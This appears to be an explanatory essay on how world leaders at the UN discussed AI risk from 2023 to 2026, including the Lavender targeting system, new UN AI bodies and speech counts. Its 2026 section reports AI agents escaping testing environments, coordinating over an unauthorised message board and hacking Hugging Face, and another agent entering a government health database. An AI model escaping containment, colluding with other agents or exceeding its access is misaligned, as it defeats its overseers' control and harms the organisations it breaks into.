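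In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an account based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender that rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. They said the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. One officer said that early in the war he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

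The army denied this, saying it did not use any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. According to the army, the system was a database for comparing different sources of intelligence, and analysts had to examine each target independently and make sure an attack was lawful. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the officers were anonymous and the army's procedures are secret. The number of targets is less contested, since the army itself had boasted about its speed.

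On either account, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since a person approved each attack. But if the officers were right, the approval involved little checking. An officer with 20 seconds, like the one with five seconds in the invented Sudland crisis, mostly has to accept the machine's answer, which falls short of the oversight Archbishop Gallagher had asked for. Routinely following the machine's list also resembles, on a small scale, the machine control Netanyahu had warned of, except that commanders could have withdrawn the list at any time.

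Israel's votes at the UN are harder to reconcile with what Netanyahu said. Its abstention in 2023 could mean that it preferred to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, where military powers can block a decision. But in November 2026 Israel opposed binding rules in Geneva as well. The 2025 resolution on military AI asked states to do little more than meet and exchange views, which is less than Netanyahu had urged them to do about AI-driven wars.

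Netanyahu had asked for cooperation between "the world's leading nations", a much smaller group than the General Assembly, and he had never asked for limits on weapons. Israel also has a special reason to reject any text on nuclear command systems, because supporting one might look like an admission that it has them. Both are fair points in his defense, and they make the votes poor evidence about his fear of machines taking control. But he had also warned about AI in war, and his government opposed the UN's attempts to address it.

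The simplest reading is that Netanyahu meant what he told Tegmark about accelerating Israel's own AI efforts. He may sincerely fear where the AI race will end, but that fear will do very little to slow the race.

### What became of the proposed institutions?

Guterres kept his promise quickly, naming the 39 members of his Advisory Body in October 2023. They came from governments, companies and universities around the world, and one of the two chairs was Carme Artigas, then Spain's minister of state for AI. The group published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The group found "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" for AI (quoted in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) but no worldwide framework, and noted that most countries had no part in the main international initiatives. Nigeria's Olatunbosun Tijani had made the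 same complaint in New York a year before.

The Advisory Body, which Guterres had set up partly in response to the alarm of 2023, made recommendations that included an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund to help poorer countries. It considered a full agency with powers to inspect and enforce but did not propose one yet. It said governments might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

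Its caution ruled out two ideas from the debate, at least for a while. Pedro Sánchez had offered to host an international AI agency in Spain, but the UN didn't create one. Nor did it create the international organisation for AI that the Holy See had asked for, which would have helped countries share scientific knowledge for peaceful purposes. The proposed panel would serve part of that purpose by sharing knowledge about AI, though not the technology itself.

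South Korea's proposal was more modest and succeeded sooner. President Yoon had said that his country would hold a global forum on AI, and it did so in Seoul in May 2024, alongside the follow-up to the Bletchley summit, which South Korea co-hosted with Britain. A forum is far easier to set up than an agency because other governments do not have to give anything up.

The Assembly accepted the idea of a scientific panel in September 2024, when it adopted the Global Digital Compact. The ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica then led almost another year of negotiations before the Assembly created the panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Spain contributed to the outcome through these negotiations, although its offer of office space went unused. Costa Rica had also helped bring about the resolution on weapons, the UN's other main project on AI.

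The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They summarise research on AI's capabilities and risks without recommending policies. The panel most resembles the climate panel, one of the models Guterres had mentioned in 2023. The new panel cannot inspect a data centre or order a company to stop, but it could address one weakness of the 2023 debate, in which leaders who feared AI and leaders who dismissed the fear both gave almost no evidence.

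Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) said it was meant to give every country a voice, because AI was "too important to be left to just a privileged few". The three challenges she named were the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies, rules that were too slow for the technology, and AI's energy use. The harms she described were biased hiring, false images, and deepfake pornography, which almost always targets women. She did not mention extinction or loss of control. Her concerns were much closer to those of Boric, Marsudi and Mottley than to those of Netanyahu or Dowden.

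The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, over the objections of the United States, which had written the Assembly's first resolution on AI two years earlier.

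## Did the same countries repeat their warnings in later years?

Some did, but few in the terms they had used in 2023. Guterres warned about AI every year, and his warnings grew stronger. Netanyahu returned to the Assembly three times but seems never to have repeated his warning. After a change of president, the United States went from asking for safe AI to mocking people who feared AI.

### Netanyahu's three later speeches

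On 27 September 2024 Netanyahu mentioned AI twice, neither time as a danger. In *Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's speech at the UN General Assembly* (Netanyahu, 2024), he listed AI with energy, water and agriculture as a field in which Israel and Saudi Arabia could cooperate after making peace. He later quoted King Solomon's saying that there is nothing new under the sun, and joked that in an age of space travel, quantum physics and AI, "some would argue that's a debatable statement".

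Netanyahu could easily have said more about AI in 2024, because he reminded the Assembly of the story he had told in 2023 about Moses and the choice between a blessing and a curse. In 2023 he had applied the story to both the Middle East and AI. In 2024 he applied it only to the Middle East, with Iran's aggression as the curse and reconciliation between Arabs and Jews as the blessing. He also brought back the map he had shown in 2023.

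The war explains much of this. Netanyahu said that he had not intended to come to New York that year and that his country was "fighting for its life". He spent most of his time on the hostages in Gaza, the fighting with Iran and its allies, and the UN's treatment of Israel.

His speech of 26 September 2025 covered similar subjects. Jewish Virtual Library's *Prime Minister Netanyahu's 2025 UN General Assembly Speech* (2025) lists its themes as Israel's victories over Iran and its allies, the remaining hostages, the accusation of genocide, and Western recognition of a Palestinian state. AI is not among them, but a summary of this length would probably have omitted mentions as brief as those of 2024. He again spoke of a curse, this time "the curse of Iran's terror axis", as quoted by the United Nations (2025).

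Netanyahu spoke again on 24 September 2026, the day after the Security Council met to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Many delegates walked out, and he invited any remaining "moral cowards" to follow them. According to the official transcript in *Netanyahu's address at the U.N. General Assembly* (Wisch-Ray, 2026), he then turned directly to Iran's nuclear sites, which he said Israel had to destroy because otherwise "we'd all be dead". Western Standard's *Netanyahu tells UN walkouts they are ‘moral cowards’ after Iran strike* covers the speech from that point to its closing passage and reports no remarks about AI.

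Netanyahu did use two pieces of technology as props in the speech. According to *מהביפר ועד הסטארלינק*, from the Israeli news site Arutz Sheva, he showed the hall a pager, to recall Israel's attack on Hezbollah through its pagers, and a Starlink terminal, which connects to the internet by satellite. He said he would leave the terminal for Iran's delegates to use when they defected. Starlink belongs to SpaceX, the company of Elon Musk, who three years earlier had helped to give Netanyahu his fear of machines in control.

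Netanyahu was prime minister throughout, so a change of government cannot explain why the warning disappeared. He may have changed his mind, but he never withdrew what he had said, and it is more likely that AI mattered less to him than the war. The war explains the omission better in 2024 than in 2026, when AI agents had just broken into other organisations' computers and many leaders were talking about it. He could have mentioned his 2023 warning in one sentence. He did remind the Assembly of an older warning, the red line he had drawn against Iran's nuclear programme from the same podium 14 years before.

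### Who kept warning in 2024 and 2025?

In 2023 Guterres listed "disruptive technologies" among several existential threats without naming AI. In 2024 he told the Assembly that two existential threats were making the world more uncertain: the climate crisis and the rapid advance of technology, "in particular, artificial intelligence", as quoted by Just Security, an American law and policy site. In 2025 he said that technology must be "our servant, not our master", which is similar to Biden's 2023 remark that people must govern the technology rather than let it govern them.

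Biden also went further in 2024, in his last address to the Assembly. He said that AI could bring great scientific progress but also carried "profound risks", and that deciding what to do about it might be the hardest test leaders ever face. One risk he described was disinformation, which can weaken elections and public trust. He still did not say that people might lose control of AI.

Chile's Gabriel Boric described a much larger danger in 2024 than he had the year before. In 2023 he talked about one schoolgirl and the fake pornographic images that boys had made of her. In 2024 he asked the Assembly to remember the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which he gave as a rule that a robot cannot harm humanity or, through inaction, let it be harmed. The first law actually protects individual human beings, so Boric's misquotation broadened it to fit the larger danger.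 Asimov added the version about humanity later.

Charles Michel of the European Council compared AI with the nuclear arms race in 2023, but in 2024 he said that common rules could promote progress and keep competition "healthy".

By 2025, many of the countries that had raised AI in 2023 seem to have stopped raising it. Nine of them spoke on the opening day in 2025, and Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* records remarks on AI from only three: Morocco, South Korea and the United States. Slovenia and Turkmenistan talked about digital technology in general. The summary has nothing on AI from Chile, Indonesia, Japan or Uruguay. Software produced the summary from recordings, and Diplo's earlier summaries missed some speakers, so more than three of the nine may have mentioned AI.

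Somalia more clearly did not repeat its warning. Its prime minister called AI's threats "new and terrifying" in 2023, but its 2025 speech was about terrorism, elections, fragile states and the economy. Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* (2025) lists 29 delegations that referred to technology of any kind on the third day of that debate. Somalia is not among them, so its 2023 wording was probably a speechwriter's flourish.

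North Macedonia did not warn about AI in 2023. In 2025, after electing a new president the year before, it told the Assembly that AI brought "incalculable risks for civilisation", in Digital Watch's paraphrase, and asked for AI to be a priority of the session. Sweden took much the same position in both years, saying that governments should support innovation and deal with the risks.

### What had happened by September 2026?

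By the 2026 debate, leaders could cite several real examples of uncontrollable machines, which they had lacked when they gave their warnings in 2023. All of the examples involved AI agents, the kind of system Dowden had worried about.

The best-known incident began in July 2026 inside OpenAI, where AI agents were working in testing environments, closed-off computer systems meant to keep programs away from the outside world. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that a swarm of these agents broke out, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

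Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed a second case during the week of the debate. He said on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. The agent did this in June and reached both public and non-public files, according to CNA's *Six big takeaways from a turbulent week of UN diplomacy*.

The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the Assembly had created the year before, published a brief on AI agents, misalignment and the loss of human control just as the Assembly was gathering. The brief described the Hugging Face attack. An Associated Press report on the Boston 25 News website summarised the scientists' warning as a "slight but real" potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

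Given the word "slight", both telling the public to expect a catastrophe and calling the danger imaginary go beyond what the scientists said. "Catastrophic and irreversible" also doesn't necessarily mean existential.

The attack on Hugging Face was less severe than the loss of control that Netanyahu and Dowden had feared, because people could still stop the agents afterwards. But it was an example of advanced AI acting against its makers' wishes, which both men's arguments had lacked in 2023. No criminal had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so it was not simply misuse. The agents also worked together over a channel nobody had approved, which makes the attack hard to dismiss as one program's glitch. It does not show that more capable systems would try to rule people.

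On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including a loss of human control. France called the meeting and argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the Council.

### Guterres and Trump in 2026

Guterres opened the debate on 22 September with his farewell address. Days earlier he had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as existential threats. He was using "existential" loosely, since he included inequality, so the list does not show that he expected AI to cause extinction.

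His proposals were more precise than those of 2023, when he had mentioned three possible models for a new AI body without choosing one. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported that he asked the countries leading in AI to share information about new safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards. He compared this to arrangements rival powers had made during the Cold War to avoid misunderstandings. He also wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, and steps towards "the responsible pacing of AI".

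Guterres did not set out a timetable or a test for responsible pacing. One possible rule would bar a company from training a more powerful model until outside testers had confirmed that its current one stays within its limits. The 2023 open letter had called for a six-month pause, regardless of what anyone learned in that time. Such a rule would instead tie a company's speed to evidence of safety, so a company whose model stayed within its limits would lose little.

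The race between companies, which Dowden cited in 2023 as an obstacle to the pause, is also an obstacle to pacing. *AI at UNGA* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) reports that three years later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council they were willing to slow down. That weakens Dowden's argument a little, but each of them may have meant that he would slow down only if his rivals did.

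Guterres added that killer robots must have no place in the future and that people must never surrender life-and-death decisions to machines. These remarks continue his long-running campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which is a separate issue from AI agents that escape their makers' control.

President Donald Trump spoke less than an hour later. He said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He also announced that AI would now officially be called "super intelligence", saying the word "artificial" made it sound fake. The speakers who followed him kept saying "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for AI that surpasses people in practically every field, so Trump's usage blurs the difference between a chatbot and the systems Dowden had warned about.

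Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes Trump as saying of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He accepted that every major technology brings challenges and said that the United States would watch this one closely, but he saw AI mainly as a contest in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Netanyahu had reasoned similarly in California in 2023, when he dismissed a pause and wanted to accelerate Israel's efforts, though he also told the Assembly that the danger was real.

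Trump mocked people who say AI is dangerous. He claimed that those who had once said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years were now saying that "AI is going to kill us all" and that robots would attack. The Associated Press traced the 12-year figure to a 2018 UN climate report, which estimated when long-term warming would pass 1.5 degrees Celsius and did not say that everyone would die.

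His argument would be weak even if the report had said so. False alarms are a fair reason to trust a forecaster less, but most of the people warning about the agents that broke into Hugging Face work on AI, not climate science. Some of them run the companies that Trump wants to win the race. His mockery also left out the incidents that had already happened that summer.

Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, criticised both men. He told the Associated Press that one had turned the issue into "a science-fiction movie" and the other into "a nonissue". He thought the useful debate was over which mechanisms give people control of powerful systems. His criticism is fair to Guterres's line about killer robots but less fair to the rest of the speech, which included two such mechanisms, joint testing and independent oversight.

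Trump rejected global control of AI, but he did not rule out every agreement. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents at about the same time. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which leaves room for dialogue that stops short of that. Netanyahu had called in 2023 for the leading nations to address AI's dangers together, and a deal between the two strongest is closer to that than anything the General Assembly has adopted.

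Spain was among the countries that urged restraint in 2026, according to SDGCounting and Kickert. This is consistent with Pedro Sánchez's view in 2023 that AI's possibilities did not outweigh its risks.

### New governments and old positions

The American reversal came from the election of a new president, not from a leader who had publicly weighed the evidence and become less afraid. Biden had called for AI to be safe before release, and he sounded more worried in his last speech than in the one before. Trump, who had never shared that position, took office in January 2025. That September he told the Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system to check whether countries were obeying the ban on biological weapons, whereas Guterres wanted AI itself to be inspected.

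South Korea also replaced its president in 2025, but its message stayed almost the same. Yoon Suk Yeol, who had called the digital divide a major cause of the economic divide in 2023, lost office after declaring martial law. His successor, Lee Jae Myung of the rival party, told the Assembly in September 2025 that if people responded passively to the AI era, they would face "a dystopia of deepening polarization and inequality". If they acted early, he said, AI's high productivity could be the foundation for innovation and prosperity.

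A year later Lee said that AI could drive prosperity and sustainable development but would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it". He promised a global AI hub where international organisations, development banks, companies and universities would work together on problems such as climate change, health and food security. Yoon had promised a global forum and help for countries with little digital technology. The two are bitter political rivals, so their shared message probably reflects South Korea's lasting interest as an exporter of chips and phones.

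Britain falls between these two cases. Labour replaced Dowden's Conservatives in July 2024. In 2025 Britain's speaker called AI the most powerful new lever for the social progress that the UN Charter promises, and described British partnerships to develop AI in Africa. The dangers he named were all forms of misuse, namely repression, crime and authoritarian states manipulating chatbots into repeating propaganda. Digital Watch's account of the speech has no mention of losing control of AI, the risk in the headline about Dowden's 2023 speech.

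By September 2026 Britain's prime minister was Andy Burnham, also of Labour. He presented his plan to business leaders on the sidelines of the Assembly rather than in a speech to the Assembly itself. He wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" that would unlock AI's potential while reducing its risks, and he said that "AI for good" would be the main focus when Britain chaired the G20 in 2027.

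Burnham's plan is broader than Dowden's in that a single global set of standards would have to include China, whereas Dowden had talked about like-minded allies. The G20 is a sensible place to seek such standards because China and the United States both belong to it. But Trump had just rejected global control, and standards loose enough for him to accept might achieve little. Burnham's plan also seems less concerned with the most extreme risks, although his principles could still cover them, since he had not yet said what they would require.

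Labour changed its tone on AI more than its policy. It kept the institute that Sunak's government had set up to test AI models, renaming it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Britain's speech that year suggested that the government had lost interest in the dangers of AI, but it was still paying researchers to look for them.

### How many speakers raised AI in 2026?

Closing the debate on 28 September 2026, the Assembly's president said that 128 of the 194 delegations (66 per cent) had raised AI, compared with only five in 2022. Diplo counted 39 speakers in 2023, and the fullest count for that year is 49. Different people made these counts, possibly using different rules, but the choice of rules moved the 2023 total only between 36 and 49, so it could hardly explain a rise to 128.

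According to a much lower count that has also circulated, 86 of 174 speakers had raised technology and AI by 26 September 2026. This count has no confirmed primary source and is too low to match the president's total. Even if all 20 remaining speakers had raised AI, the final number would have been only 106. Whoever counted 86 must have used a stricter test than the president's office did, or made a mistake.

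The 2026 figure of 86 speakers, or 49 per cent, is also not useful for a comparison with 2023, because it covers an unfinished debate and combines AI with other technology. Diplo counted 39 speakers who raised AI in 2023, or 20 per cent, which would suggest a large increase. But it also counted 94 speakers, or 48 per cent, who raised any digital subject that year, which would suggest almost no change.

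Official figures disagree on whether more speakers raised AI or climate change. The president said that more delegations had raised AI than climate change or human rights. The next day his spokesperson, Melissa Summer, said that, by a preliminary count, more than 60 per cent of speakers had mentioned AI and nearly three-quarters had highlighted climate challenges (News, *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech*, 2026). Three-quarters of 194 is about 145, well above 128. One count may have included mentions of droughts and floods, and the other only mentions of "climate change".

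Guterres had also warned in the same address that governments were rolling back women's rights. In *Strategic Blindness at UNGA 81*, an opinion article for the news agency IPS, Mohamed (2026) complained that leaders responded very differently to technology and women's rights, and that women's rights took "a back seat" while the opening speeches dwelt on technology. Summer said that women made up about 14 per cent of the speakers.
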